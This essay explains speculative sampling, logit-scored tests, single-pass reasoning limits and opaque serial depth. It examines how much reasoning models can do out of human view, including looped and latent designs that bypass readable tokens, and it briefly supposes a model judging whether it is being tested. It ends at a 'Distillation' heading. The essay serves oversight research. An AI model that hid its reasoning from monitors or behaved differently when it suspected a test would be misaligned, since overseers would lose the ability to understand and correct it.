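Large models are slow to sample from because each token needs its own forward pass. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, and Chen and colleagues independently found the same way to speed this up. A small *draft model* guesses the next few tokens, and the large *target model* checks them all in one pass:

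1. The draft model samples a few tokens, say five, one after another.
2. The target model runs once over the text with these tokens added, which gives its own distribution at each position.
3. Going from left to right, the program looks up the probability $p$ that the target model gave to the drafted token and the probability $q$ that the draft model gave to it. It accepts the token with probability $\min(1, p/q)$.
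4. At the first rejection, the program throws away the rest of the draft. It draws a replacement for the rejected token, with odds proportional to $\max(0, p - q)$ for each token in the vocabulary.
5. If it accepts the whole draft, it draws one extra token from the target model's distribution. Then the draft model continues from the new end of the text.

An example with a two-token vocabulary shows why this works. The target model gives "pie" a probability of 0.7 and "cake" 0.3, while the draft model gives them 0.4 and 0.6.

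| Token | Target | Draft | Chance of acceptance | Accepted drafts | Replacements | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pie | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| cake | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

The draft model proposes "pie" 40% of the time and "cake" 60% of the time. The program accepts every "pie" and half of the "cake" proposals. It replaces the rejected half, which is 30% of all proposals, with "pie", because "pie" is the only token to which the target model gives more probability than the draft model does. The output is therefore "pie" 70% of the time and "cake" 30% of the time, as if the target model had generated it alone.

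The same sum works for any vocabulary. Accepted drafts contribute $\min(p,q)$ to a token's probability and replacements contribute $p - \min(p,q)$, which add up to $p$. Leviathan and colleagues prove that this holds for every draft model, including one that picks tokens at random. A bad draft model makes the process slower but doesn't change the distribution of the text.

If the program accepts each drafted token with probability $\alpha$ and each draft has $\gamma$ tokens, one run of the target model yields on average

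$$\frac{1-\alpha^{\gamma+1}}{1-\alpha}$$

tokens. With an acceptance rate of 80% and drafts of five tokens, this comes to about 3.7, of which only one comes from the target model's side. Leviathan and colleagues give an example with a target model of 97 million parameters and a draft model of 6 million. Nine runs of the target model produced a sentence of 38 tokens, so the small model had proposed about 29 of them. In their tests, draft models roughly a hundred times smaller than the target usually had acceptance rates between 50% and 90%. Even a simple table of which token tends to follow which reached 20% on a translation task.

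Chen and colleagues tried the method on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, using a draft model with 4 billion. It produced text 2 to 2.5 times as fast as ordinary sampling. Chinchilla solved 47.0% of programming problems with the method and 45.1% without it, and its summaries scored almost the same either way.

Speculative sampling is now common in software that runs language models. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) cites this year's documentation for it from NVIDIA and vLLM, a widely used open-source program. Researchers are still publishing new variants, such as *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026).

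Speculative sampling produces each text as often as the target model would on its own, whatever the draft model's tendencies. If the target model would include a certain misleading claim in 5% of its answers, speculative sampling also produces that claim in 5% of answers, even if the draft model is harmless and proposed most of the words.

The replacements and the extra token arguably still involve drawing from the target model's probabilities, which a ban on sampling would forbid. An older method, rejection sampling, avoids this. Leviathan and colleagues discuss it because it looks similar to their method but accepts fewer drafts. Let $c$ be the largest value of $p/q$ over the vocabulary. The program accepts a drafted token with probability $p/(cq)$, and after a rejection it asks the draft model for another one.

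In the two-token example, $c$ is 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. The program always accepts "pie" and accepts "cake" 29% of the time. Out of 100 proposals, it keeps "pie" about 40 times and "cake" about 17 times, which is again a ratio of about 70 to 30. The draft model proposes every word in the text, and the target model only affects which ones the program keeps.

At zero temperature, a person could do this by guessing. They suggest tokens until one turns out to be the model's top choice, then move on to the next position, where the top choice depends on the tokens already accepted. The finished text is the one the model would have written, even though the person guessed every word.

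### Texts chosen in advance

Speculative sampling, rejection sampling and the guessing game all need adaptive inputs, because each new guess continues the text the model has accepted so far. The model can convey much less with fixed inputs.

Suppose researchers write 1,024 texts, run the model on each and learn only which one has the highest probability. This conveys at most

$$\log_2 1{,}024 = 10 \text{ bits}$$

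which is less than one token of GPT-2's vocabulary can carry. Proposals for low-bandwidth oracles, AI systems that may answer only by choosing from a short list, rely on the same arithmetic.

A full ranking conveys far more. There are $1{,}024!$ ways to put the texts in order, so the limit is

$$\log_2(1{,}024!) \approx 8{,}769 \text{ bits}$$

or as much as about 560 tokens can carry at their maximum. The exact scores would take up 16,384 bits at 16 bits each, and the full logits at every position many times that. So a rule that fixes the inputs but allows unlimited readings still lets a lot of information through.

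The researchers would learn little about this particular model from most of those 8,769 bits. Any competent language model ranks short, fluent sentences above garbled ones, so the researchers could predict much of the order by running a different model on the same texts. The ranking also can't be read as a message, because the researchers wrote all the sentences and the model only ordered them.

Making the pool larger helps very little if the researchers see only the winner, because each doubling adds a single bit. Choosing each set of inputs based on earlier results is much more efficient. Suppose the researchers write 1,024 possible opening sentences, keep the one with the highest score, write 1,024 possible second sentences to follow it, and so on. After ten rounds they have scored 10,240 texts, received up to 100 bits, and built a ten-sentence passage in which each choice depended on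 the ones before. A fixed pool with the same range of choices would need $2^{100}$ passages, or about $10^{30}$.

A fixed pool could in principle replace sampling if it contained every possible continuation. Golowich and colleagues note that a model's logits over all continuations of a prompt, up to some length, are enough to sample a text of that length. But with GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about $10^{94}$ continuations of 20 tokens.

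### Reweighting a fixed pool

Researchers can approximate sampling from the model they are studying by using a manageable number of texts written by another model. They give each text a weight of $p/q$, where $p$ is its probability under the model they are studying and $q$ is its probability under the model that wrote it. They then draw one text at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

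With the probabilities from the two-token example, a typical pool of ten texts contains four "pies" and six "cakes". Each "pie" has a weight of 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, and each "cake" has a weight of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The total weights are 7 for the "pies" and 3 for the "cakes", so the researchers draw "pie" 70% of the time. The draw follows the studied model's distribution even though all the texts existed before anyone saw a score.

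Reweighting works here because the pool contains both texts that the model might write. It fails if nothing in the pool is close to what the model would write. Suppose the pool is a thousand weather reports, and the model would have written a warning about a leaking valve. The probabilities over the pool always add up to 100%, so the draw still returns a weather report. It may return the same one nearly every time, because a report that is slightly less improbable than the others can take almost all the weight. Someone who saw only that report might think the model gave it a high probability.

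The researchers could catch the mistake by checking the raw scores. For example, if the model's own texts usually score about −2 bits per token and the best weather report scores −9, then the pool contains nothing like what the model would write. But the researchers still wouldn't know that the missing text concerns a valve.

Failure becomes more likely as the texts get longer. If each token from a draft model has an 80% chance of acceptance, a 100-token draft has about a 2 in 10 billion chance of being accepted in full. Speculative sampling replaces the first rejected token and starts a new draft from there. A fixed pool doesn't allow this, so it can reproduce one-word answers well but can hardly ever reproduce pages of text.

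The limit also depends on who wrote the pool. An earlier version of the model under study might produce many texts that the current version would also write. Reweighting them would then give something close to the current version's own text, even though every input was fixed. Researchers who want the protection of a fixed pool should therefore avoid filling it with texts from closely related models.

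### Tests scored from logits

The most common fixed pools are the answer options in multiple-choice tests. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to score these tests from probabilities alone. In *cloze* scoring, as in the Children's Book Test described earlier, evaluators score each answer separately, without including the other options in the prompt. In *lettered* scoring, the prompt lists the answers as A, B, C and D, and the model's answer is the letter most likely to come next. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) reports large differences between the two formats on the same questions.

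Labs also test for dangerous knowledge this way. For *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had experts write questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover knowledge that is a precursor to dangerous information or related to it, and the experts removed anything too sensitive to publish. The current version has 3,668 questions, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026). For each question, Li and colleagues compare the logits of A, B, C and D and count the highest as the model's answer, without having the model generate any text.

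The open model Yi-34B got 76.3% of the biology questions and 45.8% of the security questions right, where guessing would get 25%. After Li and colleagues applied *unlearning*, training meant to remove specific knowledge, those scores fell to 30.9% and 29.2%. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%.

A choice among four answers conveys at most two bits. The evaluators already know the right answer, so they learn only whether the model knows the biology. A useful measurement could hardly convey less of what the model would say, so the test suits a rule against sampling very well. Researchers still use the test in this form. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) keeps the original scoring program, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses the same questions.

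A low score can also mean that training has damaged the model in general. In one of Li and colleagues' comparisons, a different unlearning method lowered a smaller model's security score from 42.9% to 34.0%, but its MMLU score fell from 58.5% to 41.5%. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* warns that low WMDP scores alone don't show that a model has forgotten selectively. To check whether their unlearned models retained knowledge that their logits didn't show, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the models' hidden states. The probes did only slightly better than chance.

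High scores can also mislead. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that models beat chance on the biology questions even when shown only the answer options, presumably because the wording of the options gives some answers away. So they also used a subset of 868 questions that are harder to answer with such shortcuts.

### Logit scores and written answers

Probabilities don't carry everything that a written answer does. Recent comparisons find large differences between the scores a model gets when evaluators use its probabilities and when they use its written answers, and either score can be the higher one.

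Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, tested 36 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. They scored each answer option by its probability, then had the models write answers to the same tests and let them reason first. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, gave Qwen3-8B factual questions in several languages. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) asked 18 open models about myths, such as which figure plays a particular role in a culture's version of a story.

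| Comparison | Scored from logits | Written answers | Options shown to the writer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, MMLU | 39.9% | 62.0% | Yes |
| Same, school science (ARC-Challenge) | 46.3% | 76.2% | Yes |
| Same, graduate-level science (GPQA) | 25.9% | 31.8% | Yes |
| Wen and colleagues, multilingual facts | 90.0% | 46.9% | No |
| *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, myths | 67% | 26% | No |

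Most of the disagreement comes from whether the model sees the options when it writes its answer, as shown in the last column. Writing does better than choosing from a list when the model sees the options, but far worse when it has to come up with the answer unaided. The two numbers for Qwen3-8B may cover slightly different sets of questions, but an additional test supports this explanation. The model wrote the correct answer 75.8% of the time when the prompt contained that answer and three wrong ones, compared with 42.2% when it contained only the three wrong ones.

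Language models score higher when they are given answer options, even if they write out their answer in both cases. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested commercial chatbots on the same news questions in both formats. The chatbots got 86.9% right when choosing from a list and about 70% when answering freely. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) reports that leading models scored 12 to 39 points lower when they had to compute the answer instead of picking it. A model can sometimes work backwards from the options or eliminate the wrong ones, so a high multiple-choice score partly reflects information supplied by the people who wrote the options.

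Reasoning explains only a small part of the advantage of writing in the first three rows. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues told the models to write only the final answer, the average MMLU score was 59.4%, just 2.6 points lower than with reasoning. Most of the 22-point gap must therefore come from how evaluators read the answer off the probabilities. One likely reason is that a model spreads its probability over many ways of phrasing an answer. If the model would have written "H2O" but the option reads "water", the correct option can get a lower probability than a wrong one.

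Lettered scoring avoids that problem, but it compares only the probabilities of the letters, even if the model would have begun its answer with another word. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the most probable letter often differed from the answer that chat models of the time wrote, and considered this a particular problem for sensitive topics, where models often refuse. *MORABLES* (2025) notes that when a model does reply with only a letter, scoring the letters and reading the reply give the same answer at zero temperature.

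Logits are useful for testing dangerous knowledge because testers can read an answer from them even when the model would refuse to give one in writing. Each of the four answer letters still has a logit, and testers can take the letter with the highest one as the model's answer. The logits can therefore reveal knowledge that the generated text would have withheld, and training the model to refuse does not necessarily prevent this.

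Logits can also contain an answer that the model narrowly fails to write. Wen and colleagues deleted half of Qwen3-8B's weights, a form of compression called pruning, and looked at questions that the pruned model could answer from a list of options but could no longer answer on its own. The first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 3.5 out of 151,936 tokens. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the pruned model wrote "the 15th century" instead of "Around 1427", although the first token of "Around 1427" ranked third. A researcher reading the five tokens with the highest logits would have seen that token, but nothing to show which of the five began the better answer.

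## How much text and reasoning fit in a single pass

Rebuilding a model's text from its probabilities takes many passes, each over an input that depends on earlier results. A lab could prevent this by fixing every input in advance and running each one only once. Each run could then reveal only what the model computes in one pass through its layers. That might be little more than a guess at the next word, or it might include most of a sentence and the answer to a hard problem.

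### Later words in one hidden state

GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021, continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". At "in" it only has to predict "New", but a hidden state that favours "New" may also hold information about "York". Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, tried to decode such later tokens from a single hidden state. They compared four methods:

- a linear map from the hidden state straight to token scores
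- a linear map from the hidden state to the model's last hidden state at a later position, which the unembedding matrix then turns into scores
- a transplant, in which they ran the model on an unrelated prompt such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", replaced the hidden state at its last token with the one from "in", and checked which words followed
- the same transplant into a prompt of ten vectors that they had trained to bring out later tokens

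The table shows how often each method's top token matched the one that GPT-J-6B itself produced, at the best layer for each method.

| Method | Next token | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map to token scores | 85.7% | 27.5% | 19.4% | 14.7% |
| Linear map to last hidden state | 98.0% | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| Transplant, written prompt | 97.0% | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Transplant, trained vectors | 97.0% | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |

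For comparison, a simple count of which token usually follows which gets the second token right 20.1% of the time.

The transplants seem to predict much further ahead, but the researchers add the model's preceding real tokens before testing a later one, so a transplant that predicts the fourth token already has the first three in its input. This is probably why the written prompts do better on the fourth token than on the second. The linear maps use only the hidden state, so they are a better guide to what one pass over a fixed text reveals. Their accuracy roughly halves between the second token and the fourth.

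Even these figures overstate how well later tokens can be decoded, because Pal and colleagues tested only positions where the model had predicted the next token correctly. Later tokens were also easiest to decode where the model was most confident, and highly predictable words give a reader the least information. With trained vectors, accuracy on the second token was 95% when the model gave its next token a probability above 90%, and 26% when that probability was below 30%.

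GPT-J-6B is very small by current standards, so newer models may hold more of their future text in each hidden state. The Jacobian lens, described earlier, finds words in Claude's middle layers that the model uses only much later, though it returns them as an unordered list. So far, researchers have decoded only fragments of upcoming text from single hidden states.

### A page of text in one pass

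A pass computes a next-token distribution at every position of its input, so in principle it could output a long text all at once, but with ordinary inputs each distribution only covers what might follow the words the researcher typed. In *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) replaced those words with two trained vectors and got hundreds of correct tokens from a single pass.

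Their method leaves the model's weights unchanged and searches for an input that produces a chosen text:

1. Choose a target text of $N$ tokens, $t_1,\dots,t_N$.
2. Start with two random vectors, $e$ and $m$, of the same width as the vectors that normally represent tokens.
3. Run the model once on $e$ followed by $N-1$ copies of $m$, which gives $N$ distributions.
4. Compute the error, which is low if the first distribution favours the first target token, the second favours the second, and so on:

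$$\text{error} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid e, \underbrace{m,\dots,m}_{i-1})$$

5. Adjust $e$ and $m$ slightly to lower the error, and repeat up to 5,000 times.

The table gives the longest texts for which at least 99% of the top tokens were correct.

| Model | Passages from books | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 128 tokens | 90 tokens |
| Pythia 410M | 167 | 92 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 128 | 90 |
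| Llama 3.2 1B | 362 | 256 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 512 | 362 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 724 | 512 |

The longest of these texts would fill about a page, and none of its words went back into the model. Accuracy depends heavily on how the vectors are arranged. When Mezentsev and Oseledets used copies of a single vector, a small Llama model got only 45% of the tokens right in texts of two tokens, and 1% in texts of 256.

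This experiment measures capacity rather than the model's ability to compose text, since people chose every word of the target and training adjusted the vectors until the model produced it. The vectors are also more than large enough to store the text. In a model as wide as GPT-2 XL, two vectors contain 3,200 numbers, or 51,200 bits at 16 bits per number, while 724 tokens from its vocabulary carry at most about 11,300 bits.

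Mezentsev and Oseledets consider two explanations. The vectors might simply encode the target tokens, in which case the text is composed while people train the vectors. Or they might encode something like an opening passage, which the model then continues during the pass.

The evidence is mixed. Random words are harder to reproduce than prose, so the model's knowledge of language must contribute something. Vectors for different continuations of the same passage are also closer together than the similarity of the texts would explain, which suggests that they encode some of the context. But texts the model had written were no easier to reproduce than other prose, as we would expect them to be if the vectors were prompting the model to write as it normally does.

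A researcher who runs only ordinary texts can't enter such vectors by accident, since they don't correspond to any token in the vocabulary. But Mezentsev and Oseledets think it may be possible to train an encoder that turns questions into suitable vectors. A single pass could then output a whole answer that no person had written, and a rule that only prohibits feeding tokens back would not prevent it.

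### Answers without a chain of thought

A single token can answer a hard question, so output length often matters less than how much the model can work out before answering. Ward, Gould and Woodruff's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how much 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, can work out without writing a chain of thought (CoT). The tests used 43 sets of questions about mathematics, programming, general knowledge and other subjects. Prompts and output format restrictions kept the models from writing any reasoning before their answers.

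The researchers rated each question's difficulty in two ways. The first rating is how long a person typically needs to solve it with a calculator, pencil and paper. They had measured times for some questions, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest. The second is the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning, needed to answer correctly in eight attempts.

They then fitted a curve to each model's results. If $t$ is the time that a person needs, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

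$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where $h$ is the model's *time horizon*, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and $b$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 3 minutes and $b = 0.5$, for example, a model solves 67% of 45-second tasks, 50% of 3-minute tasks and 33% of 12-minute tasks. A horizon of 3 minutes therefore doesn't mean that the model can solve everything shorter and nothing longer.

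| Measure of difficulty | Horizon of GPT-5.5 | Doubling time | 95% interval for doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | about 3 minutes | 373 days | 167 to 691 days |
| Reasoning tokens of o3-mini | about 1,500 tokens | 437 days | 341 to 571 days |

The 3-minute estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 50 seconds to about an hour. The trend is also uncertain. When the researchers used only questions with measured human times, they estimated a doubling time of 349 days, with an interval from 166 days to more than five years.

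Models' time horizons grow faster when they can write out their reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that horizons on software tasks doubled every 182 days with a chain of thought. The trends with and without written reasoning were similar until GPT-4, then separated because most of the later progress came from written reasoning. A ban on sampling would therefore have hidden more of GPT-5.5's ability than of GPT-4's.

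If a model has memorised an answer that a person has to work out, the time the person takes doesn't measure how much the model reasoned. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions involve factual recall, but they think the overall result mostly reflects reasoning because many of the others require it. They also regard their estimates as a lower bound, because models trained to reason in writing may do unusually badly when forced to answer at once, and better prompts might improve their performance.

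A model that answers without a chain of thought may still use more than one pass. The main results use short answers, and one pass is enough if the answer is a single token, such as a letter or a small number. A surname may take several tokens, and a computer program takes hundreds. Each token goes back into the model's input and can help with later ones, even if none of them look like reasoning. Including tasks with longer answers barely changed the trend, but only the results for short answers apply to a rule against sampling.

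### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* repeats 37 of the tests with it, again without a chain of thought. Some of the improvements over GPT-5.5 are very large:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
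| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, another number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

Astra's horizon is hard to estimate because it scored at least 98% on ten of the tests, leaving too few failures on long tasks to fit a curve well. The direct fit gave a horizon of 2.5 hours with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary tests with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes. According to a summary of the same analysis, the UK AI Security Institute's estimate, which uses only mathematics, is 30 minutes.

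One reader objected that no evidence supports the imaginary failures, since Astra might well solve some tasks of two hours or more. The reader would say only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes. Even 8 minutes is more than Ward and colleagues expected so soon. Their median forecast was about 7 minutes by 2028.

A single horizon also hides a lot of variation. Among the tests that allow a separate estimate, Astra's horizon ranges from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in another model's actions. The curve with a 19-minute horizon is so flat that Astra reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 1.5 minutes.

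Subramani tested Astra on questions that he had mostly made up himself, which makes memorised answers unlikely. Several of them ask for a chemical element. The model has to identify a city, find the inventor whose name the city's airport bears, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The versions differ in how they describe the city:

| Description of the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
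|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but "the longest river flowing through Ulm" | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 20 or 50 attempts, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any attempt. Subramani concludes that Astra can do about four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for its predecessor, Sol. The test was informal, and a model might sometimes guess the answer without taking every step.

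He also notes that a person who knew the facts could answer even the hardest of these questions in under two minutes, though Astra solves some mathematics problems that take people much longer. The time a person needs is apparently a poor measure of how hard a problem is for a model to solve in a single pass. A model may be able to work on parts of a long problem at the same time, but it has to work through a chain of facts in order because each step depends on the one before.

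Astra can also use extra text in its input to do more computation. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each question, its score in competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contain nothing about the problem, but they give the model 500 or more additional positions at which to compute. Researchers can write them in advance, so the method works with fixed inputs and doesn't require the model to generate text. It doesn't help on every task, and adding ten numbers lowered the score on a test of strategic reasoning by 14 points.

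Ward and colleagues think three minutes of reasoning might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to comply with an instruction or whether a scenario looks like a test, but they doubt it is enough for complex long-term plans. Choosing a reply for its effect on a reader could be one such decision, so limited room for reasoning doesn't rule out speech as address, at least in its simplest forms.

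### Why layers limit reasoning

Each layer of a transformer performs many calculations at once, but it can't start until the layer before it has finished. A single pass can therefore do a lot of work in parallel but only a limited amount in sequence.

Suppose someone swaps pairs of cups in a row of five, and the task is to say where each cup ends up. The obvious method goes through the swaps one at a time, so 1,000 swaps take 1,000 steps. A faster method combines pairs of consecutive swaps into 500 rearrangements, then combines those into 250, and so on. The calculations within a round don't depend on each other, so they can all run at the same time, and ten rounds are enough. Doubling the number of swaps adds one round.

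Complexity theorists study such limits with *circuits*, networks of simple operations called gates. A circuit's *depth* is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. *TC0* is the class of problems that circuits can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input, with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The gates may take many inputs, and some output the majority value of their inputs. Adding a list of numbers is in TC0, but tracking five cups through any number of swaps probably isn't, although nobody has proved this.

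*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) summarises results showing that a circuit of limited depth can do everything that a transformer with a fixed number of layers does in one pass. Depending on the assumptions, this depth is either constant or grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Tracking the cups through arbitrarily many swaps is commonly believed to be outside TC0. If so, no fixed transformer could do it in one pass under the assumptions that place transformers in TC0.

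Written steps remove this limit. If the model writes down the order of the cups after each swap, every pass only has to apply one swap to the order it wrote last. The number of sequential steps can grow with the length of the problem. In theory, a transformer that writes enough steps can solve any problem an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a power of the input's length.

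Brown-Cohen and colleagues give planning as another example. Under widely believed conjectures, circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically can't find the best sequence of actions in a general setting where each action has uncertain results. They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to plan much in one pass. This is somewhat reassuring for microscope AI, whose developers hope the model does not search for ways to reach a goal.

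However, these theorems apply to inputs of unlimited length and don't establish what a particular model can do with a particular prompt. A model with dozens of layers might have room for the ten rounds that 1,000 swaps require. The theorems also don't rule out a model memorising common cases.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues quantify the idea for individual models with *opaque serial depth*, the longest calculation a model can do between two points that people can read. In an ordinary language model, the readable points are the tokens. Each token's depth is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes it from the tokens before it, and the model's opaque serial depth is the largest of these depths.

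Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impossible, so in practice they calculate an upper limit from the model's design. Multiplying or adding two numbers counts as one step. Adding 1,600 numbers takes 11 steps, because one can add them in pairs, then add the 800 results in pairs, and so on. For the open Gemma 3 models from Google, this gives:

| Model | Depth for an input of $T$ tokens | Depth at maximum length |
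|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | $4{,}370 + 8\log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | $6{,}036 + 10\log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | $8{,}482 + 16\log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the input adds only 20 steps to the depth of the largest model. Extra tokens, such as the counting numbers in the Astra tests, therefore let a model do more work in parallel but add hardly any sequential steps.

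With a 1,000-token chain of thought, the 27B model can perform up to about 11.7 million sequential steps, because each pass can build on the tokens from earlier ones. Its opaque serial depth is still at most 11,662, since a reader sees a token after every pass. Without sampling, the model is limited to about a thousandth as many sequential steps. Many problems need few sequential steps, so the share of problems it can solve need not fall by the same factor.

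The figures depend on the counting rules. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, allow any operation on two 32-bit numbers as a single step. They also specify which outputs count as readable: tokens that the model learned to use by imitating text or other material that people can understand. For standard transformers, Redwood Research, the AI safety group where they work, gives the approximation

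$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 T\rceil + 17\big)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the width, and the brackets mean rounding up. For GPT-2 XL with a full window, this is $48 \times (44 + 10 + 17) = 3{,}408$. A more careful count gives 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, less than half of the figure from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, so one should compare models only under the same rules.

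The measure can also overstate what a model can do. About 12,200 of the steps counted for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from China, come from a procedure that repeatedly rescales 16 numbers in each layer. Redwood Research considers this a flaw in the definition, because such a small procedure can't do dangerous reasoning.

Depth has grown slowly. If past trends continue, Redwood Research expects it to double every three to four years, while the time horizon without a chain of thought has doubled roughly every year. Models therefore seem to have improved mainly by doing more with the steps they have. Astra is an example. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, yet it solves far harder problems without a chain of thought than GPT-4 could. A limit on depth rules out very long chains of reasoning, but we can infer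 little from it about how hard a problem a model can solve within that limit.

The definition also assumes that people can read tokens but not hidden states. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this may be too strict, since the logit lens might make some hidden states readable. If a lens reliably showed every intermediate result, the unreadable stretches would be much shorter. Current lenses show only some of them, and Redwood Research doubts that such tools will fully replace a written chain of thought.

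### Diffusion models

A *diffusion language model* starts with a row of blanks or random tokens and improves the whole row over several rounds, instead of writing from left to right. In designs such as LLaDA and Dream, each round takes in a row with some tokens still blank and outputs a new row.

A single pass of such a model gives a distribution for every blank. A researcher who runs it on a question followed by 100 blanks gets a rough draft of a 100-token answer without feeding any output back in. One pass of GPT-2 XL on the same question would give a distribution for only the first token of the answer.

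The words in the draft may not fit together, though. Suppose the answer should be "New York" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability. One pass assigns 50% each to "New" and "Los" in the first position, and 50% each to "York" and "Angeles" in the second. Drawing the two words separately then produces "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. A second round fixes this, because once "New" is in place, the model can favour "York". One pass of a diffusion model therefore conveys more of an answer's content than one pass of an ordinary model, but fitting the words together still depends on later rounds.

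For LLaDA and Dream, the opaque serial depth is that of a single round, because people can read the tokens after each one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues caution that depth doesn't capture everything that makes a chain of thought useful. A chain of thought often sets out the reasoning in order, as a person would, and a series of half-finished drafts may not. Other diffusion models, including Google's DiffusionGemma, pass vectors as well as tokens from one round to the next. Their depth grows with the number of rounds, since information can travel through all of them without becoming text.

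### Models that loop

A *looped transformer* sends its hidden states through the same layers more than once before it outputs a token. Raschka's recent article on Astra and looping describes two open models of this kind. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice, for 44 effective layers, and Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, for 192. In some other designs, the model sets the number of loops for each token.

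*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...* (Kahn, 2026) covers a report by The Information that part of Astra uses looping. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than about competitors who might adopt the method and take it further. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra loops but notes that OpenAI hasn't officially confirmed it, and he attributes most of the model's success to better training and data.

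Subramani suggests that looping might explain Astra's results on chains of facts, even if the model's total depth is only moderate. A model may store the next fact in an early layer but only determine that the fact is needed in a later one. An ordinary pass can't go back to retrieve it, whereas a looped model runs the early layers again. The hidden states can also carry far more information into the next loop than a written token could. Nobody outside OpenAI can test this explanation without access to the model.

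Latent chains of thought can increase opaque serial depth more than loops do. In COCONUT, the model feeds its last hidden state back into its first layer instead of choosing a token, and it can repeat this many times before it writes anything. With 1,000 such steps, its opaque serial depth would be 1,000 times that of one pass, which is about as much sequential computation as a written chain of thought of the same length.

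| Design | What carries information to the next round | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Tokens | One pass |
| LLaDA and Dream | Tokens | One round |
| DiffusionGemma | Tokens and vectors | Grows with the number of rounds |
| Looped transformer | Hidden states | Grows with the number of loops |
| COCONUT | Hidden states | One pass times the number of steps |

A rule against sampling doesn't restrict the last two designs, because neither produces a token between rounds. A looped model could work through a long argument and give researchers only the final logits, leaving them less to read than if it had written out its reasoning. A lab that relies on single passes to keep a model's reasoning short would also have to limit the depth of each reading. It can set that limit before training starts, because calculating the depth requires only the model's design and the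 lab's plans for training and running it.

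## What recorded logits pass on to another model

Limiting the depth of each reading restricts what a model can work out before people see its logits, but not what happens to the logits afterwards. If a lab stores them, other models can learn from them to imitate the first model's predictions. Sometimes these models also acquire the first model's preferences, even though no one can find those preferences in the records.

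### Distillation

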